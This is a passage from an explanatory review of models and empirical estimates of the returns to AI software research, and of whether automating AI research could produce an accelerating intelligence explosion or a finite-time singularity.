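The same thing happens whenever each doubling takes a fixed fraction $q$ of the time taken by the last. If the first takes a time $D$, the whole series adds up to

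$$D + Dq + Dq^2 + \dots = \frac{D}{1-q}.$$

In Forethought's accelerating lab, $D$ is two months and $q$ is 0.75, so the AI becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. In Chan and colleagues' example, this takes about 19 months, and progress becomes ten times faster less than two months before then. If $q$ is 1 or more, the doublings never get shorter and their total length has no limit, so $A$ keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

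Researchers who use these models don't expect infinite progress. Chan and colleagues note that AI researchers would have to solve some problems in sequence, and that hardware speed is limited. In their example, the twentieth doubling would take less than a day. Ho and Whitfill write that even infinitely many Alec Radfords, the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

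Ord partly defends the models, because a model that is wrong about how a process ends can still be right about most of it. An exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria in a dish well until they begin to run out of food. An intelligence explosion might likewise follow the Jones model for many doublings and then level off. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some things, and even the best possible neural network might be far worse than some other design running on the same chips.

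In the model, levelling off means that $r$ falls. Forethought reasons that $r$ must be zero at the limit of what the hardware can do, where no amount of research can improve the software, so it must fall below 1 before then. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought sees no good reason to expect it just above human level, partly because the first AI to automate research will probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. This suggests that AI could learn much more efficiently, although comparisons between brains and computers are very rough.

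Some measures can also become infinite harmlessly. Ord points out that this is true of both the time horizon and the average time a system works before making a mistake, which would become infinite if the system were merely perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

### Other kinds of accelerating growth

With a fixed amount of compute, the Jones model makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of $A$:

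$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}, \qquad p = 1+\lambda-\beta.$$

The exponent $p$ is above 1 exactly when $r$ is, though the two usually differ. Both are 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example, but only because $\beta$ happens to be very close to 1. Ord's main criticism is that this power-law form is an assumption. It allows only two kinds of lasting growth at or above the exponential rate. If $p$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if $p$ is even slightly higher, $A$ reaches infinity in finite time.

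Other equations give results in between. To find out whether $A$ reaches infinity, Ord writes the speed of progress as any function $f(A)$. A small gain $dA$ then takes a time $dA/f(A)$, and the whole climb takes

$$\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

If this total is finite, $A$ reaches infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord's example of growth without one is

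$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A.$$

Here the growth rate is $\log A$, which grows without limit, so $A$ eventually outgrows every exponential. But the integral is infinite, so $A$ never becomes infinite in finite time. Each doubling takes less time than the last, roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and the sum of that series is infinite.

Suppose $A$ starts at 2 under this rule and takes 4.5 months to double, as in Chan and colleagues' example. The table compares this rule with the power laws.

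| Months until $A$ has grown | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold | 512-fold | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $r = 1.39$ | 4.5 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| $A\log A$ | 4.5 | 9 | 12 | 15 | Never |
| Power law, $r = 1$ | 4.5 | 14 | 23 | 41 | Never |
| Power law, $r = 0.72$ | 4.5 | 18 | 42 | 151 | Never |

For more than a year, $A$ is larger under the $A\log A$ rule, which never reaches infinity, than under the power law, which does. At 19 months, when the power law reaches infinity, $A$ has grown about 200,000-fold under the $A\log A$ rule. Someone watching the first nine doublings could not reliably tell the two rules apart, and for most practical purposes it would hardly matter which was true. Ord similarly argues that returns above 1 over the range researchers can observe are evidence for a singularity but can't establish one, because the outcome also depends on returns at levels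 that no AI has reached.

Ord thinks $A\log A$ growth could arise if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, because there are more colleagues to learn from. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation, partly because it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. But Ord admits this is a narrow possibility, since even a little duplicated effort, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, would make growth slower than exponential.

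There is some evidence for the power law. Forethought compares it with experience curves, in which the cost of a product falls by a similar percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But these curves measure production rather than research, and Forethought concedes that a mistake about the form of the equation could overturn its analysis. Ho and Whitfill are more doubtful. Jones designed the model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times within a few years.

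### How long each round takes

Ord's other criticism is that the Jones equation treats feedback as continuous, so that even the smallest improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In fact, an AI has to find an improvement and the lab has to build it into a new system before that system can start work. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and in AI research it can be months. He compares the process to the howl of a microphone picking up sound from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is how long it takes to cross the gap.

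If the generation time can't fall below some positive minimum, $A$ can't become infinite in finite time, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount, however large.

A modified version of Chan and colleagues' example shows how much difference this could make. It rounds $\beta$ to 1 and lets improved AIs join the research only once every three months. If the continuous version still takes 4.5 months for its first doubling, each round adds about $0.4A^{1.4}$. Starting from 1, $A$ reaches 2 after six months, 5 after a year and 18 after a year and a half. Without the delay, $A$ would become infinite about two weeks after that, but with the delay it reaches about 2,400 after two and a half years. In the last of those rounds, $A$ doubles every five weeks on average, and the doubling time is still falling even though the generation time is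 still three months.

A true singularity requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, would all fit into two years. But if the rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 1/n of a year, their total length grows without limit. The size of the gains matters surprisingly little. If the rounds keep halving in length, $A$ becomes infinite in a finite time even when each round adds only the same fixed amount.

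Forethought suggests that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a lab could cut the run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new model. Ord accepts that this could work for a while but expects training times to reach a floor. An AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. The fastest improvement loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out early.

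Ord therefore thinks an explosion might pass through several phases. Growth would begin exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortened each round of improvement. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth might become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off near some ceiling. This is less extreme than a singularity, but it could still be fast. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it again, each year would bring a decade of progress.

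### Smarter AIs and more AIs

As Ord complains, the model counts a smarter AI as if it were more AIs, and this is its most serious omission. The equation $L = CA$ is literally true when better software lets a lab run twice as many copies of the same system, but it has no separate term for gains in capability. Chan and colleagues assume that capability gains raise the effective number of researchers in proportion to training efficiency, and they call this assumption potentially questionable.

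Forethought deals with the problem by defining one doubling of $A$ as an improvement in capability that adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. This makes the algebra correct, but nobody can measure $A$ this way without already knowing how much research a smarter AI can do, and there is almost no evidence on that.

Treating ability as a number of copies also leads to strange conclusions. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. Tadepalli objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If a smarter AI can find ideas that no number of weaker ones would, $r$ could be higher than the usual estimates. But Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual estimates could also be too high, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more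 slowly than effective compute.

Even identical copies may not be as useful as the model implies. In the model, with any positive $\lambda$, a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects with the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design changes, test them and then build on the results. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough for many teams to run their tests at once, could help, but at any given time only so many researchers can usefully work in parallel.

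Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, an $r$ above 1 still leads to an explosion. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than $A$, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely, even when $r$ is above 1. An $r$ below 1 still rules out an explosion in Trammell's model.

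AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy starts with everything the original had learned, and it can read another copy's code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers that can work together. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a much smaller group of people.

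The model also ignores the compute that experiments need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if extra thinking is a poor enough substitute for experiments, $r > 1$ is not sufficient for an explosion. Instead, $\beta$ would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since even a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

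Researchers could test some of these assumptions directly. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model as efficiently as possible, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before they begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Historical data can't easily separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas becoming harder to find, because research workforces and technology have usually grown together.

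## Estimates of the returns to software research

Past data can still give a rough value for $r$, the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. The usual method comes from growth economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) expresses economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It finds that in many industries the number of researchers has risen while their productivity has fallen sharply.

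### Dividing one growth rate by another

In the Jones model, when growth is steady, $r$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Forethought gives a simple example covering algorithms of all kinds, not only AI. Sherry and Thompson surveyed the history of many algorithm families and found that the median family became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, employment in American programming jobs grew about 12-fold, and the number of computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an $r$ of 4.

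Counting doublings gives a similar answer. Growth of 28 per cent a year for 44 years amounts to nearly 16 doublings. A 12-fold increase in programmers is 3.6 doublings, so efficiency doubled about 4.4 times for each doubling of the workforce. Measuring the workforce by bachelor's degrees instead gives a 25-fold increase, which is 4.6 doublings, and an $r$ of 3.4.

The choice of algorithm makes a much bigger difference. Nearly half the families in the survey hardly improved, which would put their $r$ near zero. About a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year, which would put their $r$ above 10 if their research workforces grew at the same 7 per cent. Forethought advises treating the estimate of 4 with great caution.

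The ratio equals $r$ only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. It is too low when that rate is rising and too high when it is falling. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the true $r$ is 1, and the research workforce is growing by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 10 per cent. The ratio is then 0.5, but in the Jones model efficiency growth would keep rising until it reached 20 per cent.

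*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that the ratio can still work reasonably well without steady growth if research input keeps rising and $\lambda$ is large. The ratio can be misleading if $\lambda$ is small. In that case, adding researchers makes little difference to the pace of progress, so efficiency rises mainly because some research is always going on.

Some economists reject the inference altogether. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that research effort has grown much faster than productivity in agriculture and most other sectors. But they deny that this is evidence of researchers becoming less productive, and they doubt that such models can show whether ideas are getting harder to find. The objection applies to software too, because the ratio of the two growth rates measures $r$ only if something like the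 Jones equation is true.

Estimates of $r$ for other fields vary widely. Bloom and colleagues estimate about 0.32 for the whole American economy. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, but warns that these may be too high. We therefore shouldn't expect every technology to have an $r$ near 1.

### Chess and four other kinds of software

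The best data on software come from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains from 2013 to 2024 into equivalent increases in computing time. A change that raises the rating as much as doubling the old version's computing time counts as doubling efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

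This gave an $r$ of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are roughly normal and nothing else is wrong with the estimate, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the true value is above 1. Chess is also one of the few cases in which the data measure how much computation a program needs to run, and reducing that amount lets a lab run more copies of an AI.

Even the chess estimate depends on statistical choices. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network. A model that allows only small random fluctuations would fit this jump poorly, so Erdil and colleagues used models that allow sudden jumps. They found that their estimate of $r$ changed substantially depending on how they modelled the randomness.

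Most other fields have much less data. The Jones equation has three unknown constants, so fitting it requires measurements of efficiency on at least four dates, even if the measurements are perfect. For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values for the constants and gives more weight to those that fit the observed growth. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

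The four fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error), linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true). Research input was measured by the number of people publishing relevant papers. The central estimates were 1.4 for vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers, but none was statistically significantly above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* places more weight on the lower estimate for chess, which it says has better data.

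A useful measure of research input should at least predict progress better than assuming that input makes no difference. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice, often no measure clearly does. This doesn't mean that research is useless, because if research and efficiency have both risen smoothly for years, the data contain little information about how efficiency responds to research.

### Estimates for AI

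In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to three fields of AI, using counts of published papers from the OpenAlex database. Their central estimates of the returns were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The estimate for reinforcement learning was also above 1, but its 90 per cent interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

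They also made an estimate that doesn't depend on papers, using figures for OpenAI since late 2022. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency across the field grew about threefold. The corresponding continuous growth rates (the natural logarithms of these factors) are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1.

To combine staff and compute into one measure of research input, Ho and Whitfill needed to know how much each contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. After considering adjustments for non-research staff and pay in company shares, they gave compute a weight of about two thirds. This assumes that companies in a competitive market spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. The result is

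$$r = \frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone would instead give 1.3, because it credits all the progress to people. If compute stopped growing, only the part of research input that comes from thinking could increase. Ho and Whitfill show that under a standard assumption about how thinking and compute combine, this cuts the effective $r$ to a third, or about 0.32. The same data can therefore give 1.3, 0.96 or 0.32, depending on how compute is treated.

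Forethought reached its range by judgement rather than by fitting a model. It began with the estimates for vision and other software, then raised them by up to a factor of two to account for improvements outside the main training algorithm, and perhaps by another factor of two to account for gains in capability. Its best guess was that $r$ is currently between 1 and 4, which it reduced to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of hardware.

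Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It starts with the computer vision figure and makes five adjustments:

| Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training stage | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
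| No larger scale of hardware brings new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its physical limits | 1.2 |

Some of these adjustments are based on evidence. The reduction from 3 to 1.7, for example, comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. One held performance fixed and showed efficiency doubling every 16 months, while the other gave a doubling time of nine months. Other adjustments are closer to guesses. The last one rests on the assumptions that software could still improve by about ten orders of magnitude and that $r$ falls evenly to zero along the way.

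The final estimate is close to the starting one only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The first adjustment assumes that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of the number of AI researchers. If it were equivalent to only one, the same steps would give a final estimate of about 0.6.

Tadepalli uses the cost of running a finished model instead of the cost of training it. He gives half the weight to an estimate based on falling prices for open models and splits the other half among three estimates of training efficiency. The weighted average growth rate is 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing it by a growth rate of 0.86 for staff at leading AI companies gives 1.07. In Tadepalli's simulations, which vary both growth rates within plausible ranges, this ratio is above 1 in 56 per cent of cases. Tadepalli estimates a separate return for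 capability.

| Source | Field | Measure of research input | $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues, as above | Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues, as above | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
| Erdil and colleagues, as above | Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
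| Erdil and colleagues, as above | SAT solvers | Authors | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Papers | Above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI staff and compute | 0.96 | None given |
| Forethought | Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and degrees | 4 | None given |
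| Forethought | AI software | Judgement from several fields | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Running costs of AI | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are not directly comparable. Those for chess and Tadepalli's estimate are 95 per cent intervals, those for Ho and Whitfill's fields and Erdil and colleagues' vision estimate are 90 per cent intervals, and the rest are judgements.

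### Papers and headcounts

A count of authors or employees treats every researcher as equally productive, whereas a count of papers, which Ho and Whitfill used, gives more weight to those who publish more. If a field grows so fast that newcomers are less able than existing researchers, a headcount overstates the growth of research effort, which makes the estimate of $r$ too low. Spending can also overstate that growth, because part of a budget increase may go to higher salaries. Better tools have the opposite effect. AI companies now use AI systems for much of their coding, so their research effort has probably grown faster than their staff, which would make an estimate of $r$ based on recent headcounts too high.

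Deciding whose work to count is also hard. For chess programs, the relevant workforce could be the few people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of $r$.

This choice alone can determine whether an estimate of $r$ is above or below 1. Tadepalli notes that the number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23 per cent a year, far more slowly than at the leading companies. Dividing the same efficiency growth of 0.92 by this slower growth would give an $r$ of about 4.4. Adding experimental compute to the leading companies' research input would instead give an $r$ of 0.8.

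Ideas also spread between fields. Many language models use residual connections, which carry signals past some of a network's layers. That idea drew heavily on research in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that research, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose work the company builds on.

The direction of this error depends on how fast the missing group has grown. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, in both people and compute. Including it would therefore lower the growth of research input and raise $r$. But the correction might be small if academic ideas seldom work at the scale of the largest models.

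### Efficiency in training and in running

The feedback loop described by the Jones model depends most directly on how many AI researchers a lab can run, but most estimates for AI measure how much compute a lab needs to train a model. The reinforcement learning estimate instead measures how much experience an AI needs to learn. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns are under these measures.

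Using training efficiency to estimate $r$ could make the estimate too high or too low. In Tadepalli's sources, running efficiency grows at a rate of 1.17 and pretraining efficiency at 0.99, so switching from pretraining to running efficiency would raise $r$ by less than a fifth. But a lab can also use more efficient training to build a more capable model. Estimates based on training efficiency are too low if the gain in capability is worth more than a proportional increase in the number of copies, and too high if it is worth less.

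### Growing compute

Every estimate for AI comes from a period in which labs had more computing power each year. This probably makes $r$ too high for predicting progress on fixed hardware. More compute allowed researchers to run more experiments, so some of the progress credited to their thinking was due to chips. Some of the measured efficiency gains also came from running the transformer at ever larger scale. And a new scale of hardware may offer easy gains that nobody has looked for yet.

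The correction could be large. Ho and Whitfill reduce their estimates to a third for a lab whose compute has stopped growing, which gives about 0.63 for language models and about 0.42 for computer vision. The interval for language models is then about 0.36 to 1.07, almost entirely below 1.

This may overcorrect, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with fixed hardware could run more of them. Forethought adds that AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. These arguments are weaker if the most useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs.

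### Improvements after pretraining

Most estimates for language models count only pretraining and leave out improvements made afterwards, such as fine-tuning, better instructions and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which one such improvement often helped more on particular tasks than a fivefold increase in training compute.

Leaving out gains from post-training makes $r$ too low, especially in estimates based on company headcounts, which include the people who produce those gains. Forethought thinks that including these gains, along with methods for running models faster, might raise $r$ by up to a factor of two. Davidson and Houlden raise $r$ by a smaller factor, about 1.45, partly because improvements to the same underlying model may soon run out.

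Ho and Whitfill also assumed that software had improved at a constant rate. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, a long-run average understates the recent rate. Correcting for this could raise or lower the estimated returns, because research effort may have accelerated too.

### A value of λ above 1

Chan and colleagues take an average $\lambda$ of 1.40 from Ho and Whitfill. This is above the usual theoretical cap of 1, and evidence from other fields also suggests a lower value. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input.

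This is probably because one average growth rate can't determine both exponents. If growth has been steady, a $\lambda$ of 0.70 with a $\beta$ of 0.505 fits exactly as well as 1.40 with 1.01, because the ratio is the same. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the high exponents are unrealistic, but hope that the data still give a reasonable estimate of $r$. This is plausible for a field that has grown steadily for a long time, but less so for language models, where staff, compute and methods have all changed very quickly.

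### Why so many estimates straddle 1

AI efficiency and AI research effort have grown at similar rates, so the ratio of their growth rates, $r$, is close to 1, and modest errors can move it from one side of 1 to the other. Published estimates of efficiency growth for language models range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort grew 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did, those estimates imply an $r$ between 0.48 and 2.7. Uncertainty about research effort widens this range further.

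The number of estimates above 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates share much of their data. Erdil and colleagues' figure, the starting point of Davidson and Houlden's estimate, and Tadepalli's average are all partly based on the same measurement of progress in image recognition. Several estimates also use the same figures for language models or for OpenAI's staff. If the shared data is wrong, the estimates will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

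On balance, the evidence suggests that $r$ is around 1 or somewhat higher while compute keeps growing. The case for an $r$ above 1 with fixed compute is considerably weaker. It depends on whether post-training and gains in capability would offset what labs lose when their compute stops growing, and researchers have estimated all three effects largely by judgement.

### What company records could show

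Companies could supply some of the missing data quite easily. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI developers to report how quickly their algorithms improve and what fraction of research contributions comes from AI. They also want to know how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Spending on running AI researchers will become more important to track as AI does more of the work, because headcount will become a worse measure of research effort.

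Tadepalli's priority is to measure how fast efficiency grows in the leading models. In his simulations, knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 11 per cent for knowing the growth of research input.

A detailed record of research inputs and efficiency gains would be much more useful than another average growth rate. The chess estimate is relatively precise because Stockfish's developers have years of data on what they tested and how much each version improved. An AI company presumably has similar records of its own experiments. With monthly data on efficiency, staff and compute, researchers could check whether the Jones equation fits, which they can't do with a single growth rate.

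Ho and Whitfill also suggest looking at who makes the discoveries. If most come from the labs with the most compute, compute is probably a serious constraint. If the same few people make them repeatedly, researchers' ability may matter more than their number.

### Experiments to measure r

Records can't fully solve the problem, because companies have usually expanded their staff and compute together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and comparing how much they discover. A lab could also randomly vary the number of people on each team.

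Suppose doubling a team's compute raises its pace of progress by 40 per cent, and doubling its staff raises it by 20 per cent. The corresponding elasticities are $\log_2 1.4 \approx 0.49$ and $\log_2 1.2 \approx 0.26$. Their sum, 0.75, is $\lambda$ for the two inputs together. To find $\beta$, the lab would hold staff and compute constant and measure how long each successive doubling of efficiency takes. If each doubling took 1.5 times as long as the last, $\beta$ would be $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58$.

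In this example, $r$ is $0.75/0.58$, or about 1.3, when staff and compute grow together. With fixed compute, only the response to extra staff counts, and the effective value is $0.26/0.58$, or about 0.45. Progress after full automation would therefore slow down if hardware were fixed, although a forecaster who had only the first number would expect it to accelerate.

Real teams would be harder to study. They share ideas, so giving one team more compute might also help the others. Progress is erratic, so a lab might need many teams to detect a difference of 20 per cent. The groups of AI agents that Trammell proposes would be easier to vary in size and could start each trial with the same knowledge.

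Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually do, a lab with fixed hardware could rely on small experiments, and the estimates of $r$ would need a smaller reduction to account for growing compute. But testing this at the largest scale requires as much compute as a leading company's main training run, so very few organisations could do it.

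Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, as Patel and Han later did with small models. If most progress comes from data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely. That inference is uncertain because AI systems can also filter data, check answers and write new practice problems. Another experiment could test how much of that work AI can take over by comparing datasets made by AI with datasets made by people.

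## What a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies

The standard model has only one measure of research labour, so any outstanding researcher is worth some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli's puzzle is that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford. That seems wrong, because a thousand students could try many more variations on a known method but might all miss the same idea, and another thousand might miss it too.

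Counting copies is a poor measure of the value of better algorithms near human level if no number of students could replace Radford. The standard model converts gains in ability into extra copies at a fixed rate. That rate could easily be too low for work that needs a rare idea and too high for work that any careful person can do.

There is a reasonable defence of the conversion. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation more able speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, and that tripling the staff would do the same. If each further standard deviation has the same effect, a gain of five standard deviations makes progress 7.6 times as fast. The model treats this as having 243 times as many researchers. A real lab with 243 times the staff would not speed up that much, but the model still gives the right speed for the more able researchers.

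This defence depends on every step up in ability being worth the same, which may not be true above the human range. People have already searched hard for the ideas they are able to find. An AI more able than anyone before it would be the first to reach some ideas, and might find many of them easy. Comparing the best researcher in a field with the tenth best might show early signs of this, although luck and opportunity would be hard to separate from ability.

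### Two kinds of progress

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. He holds fixed the number of human researchers, $L$, and the compute that runs the AI. He defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do at all, $\alpha$, and efficiency as the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Unusually, an AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.

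The tasks in AI research depend on one another. Twice as much code helps little if nobody has decided what to test. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one research input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total research output. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for these tasks, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a figure from a model of automation across the whole economy.

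Let $X$ be the labour that AI supplies, counted in human researchers. Total research labour is then

$$R = \left[\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{-s} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{-s}\right]^{-1/s}.$$

Here $s$ is $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$, or about 0.64, and the two fractions are the amounts of labour that each AI task and each human task gets. The formula stops applying when AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread thinly across them. People then help with those tasks again, and the total is $L + X$. The table shows total research labour as a multiple of what the human researchers would supply alone.

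| AI labour per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 958 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 units per human researcher increases the total from 4.3 to only 5.8, because the people doing the other half can't keep up. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities that improve slowly come to limit the whole. Greater capability doesn't always help either when AI labour is scarce. With 10 units per researcher, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing, because the same labour has to cover more work. A lab reaches the very large totals only by increasing both AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do.

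For progress to keep accelerating, research labour has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli therefore calculates two kinds of returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times the AI's labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, which is $r$ measured by the cost of running a model. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table's bottom row doubles. That ceiling is

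$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}},$$

so with $\sigma$ at 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises it about sixfold. Both returns have to be above 1. The lower one determines whether progress eventually speeds up, and a surplus in the other can't make up for it.

In this model, there are always some tasks that only people can do, but progress can still accelerate if the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough.

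### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own model development into 378 categories of work and rated how far AI had automated each, but released only the totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead.

He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. To work out what share of research a given horizon covers, he also needs to know how researchers' working hours divide between short and long tasks. He assumes that, when $T$ is large, the share of hours spent on tasks longer than $T$ is proportional to $T^{-k}$. Fitting this curve to METR's test tasks gives a $k$ of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If people still do half the work, one doubling reduces their share to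 20 per cent, a second to 8 per cent and a third to about 3 per cent.

Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to increasing compute, which a lab with fixed hardware would lose. With research staff growing at a rate of 0.86, the capability returns are

$$\frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61)\times 0.86} \approx 3.5.$$

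Tadepalli's more exact figure is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research labour elevenfold.

This is a lot to infer from METR's tasks. Tadepalli fits $k$ only to the 15 of 96 tasks in his sample that take people more than four hours. With a one-hour cutoff, $k$ falls to 0.52 and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting $\sigma$ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, has a similar effect. With both changes, the returns are about 0.5. The longest task in the sample took people 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last months.

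A task's length is also an imperfect guide to whether AI can do it. For example, a senior researcher might need only five minutes to decide which of two projects to drop, so Tadepalli's rule would imply that AI automated that decision years ago.

### Efficiency as the likelier constraint

The efficiency returns, at 1.07 with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52, are much closer to the threshold of 1 than the capability returns. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations, only the capability returns were in 37 per cent, only the efficiency returns were in 7 per cent, and neither was in the remaining 7 per cent. The efficiency returns were lower than the capability returns in 80 per cent of the simulations.

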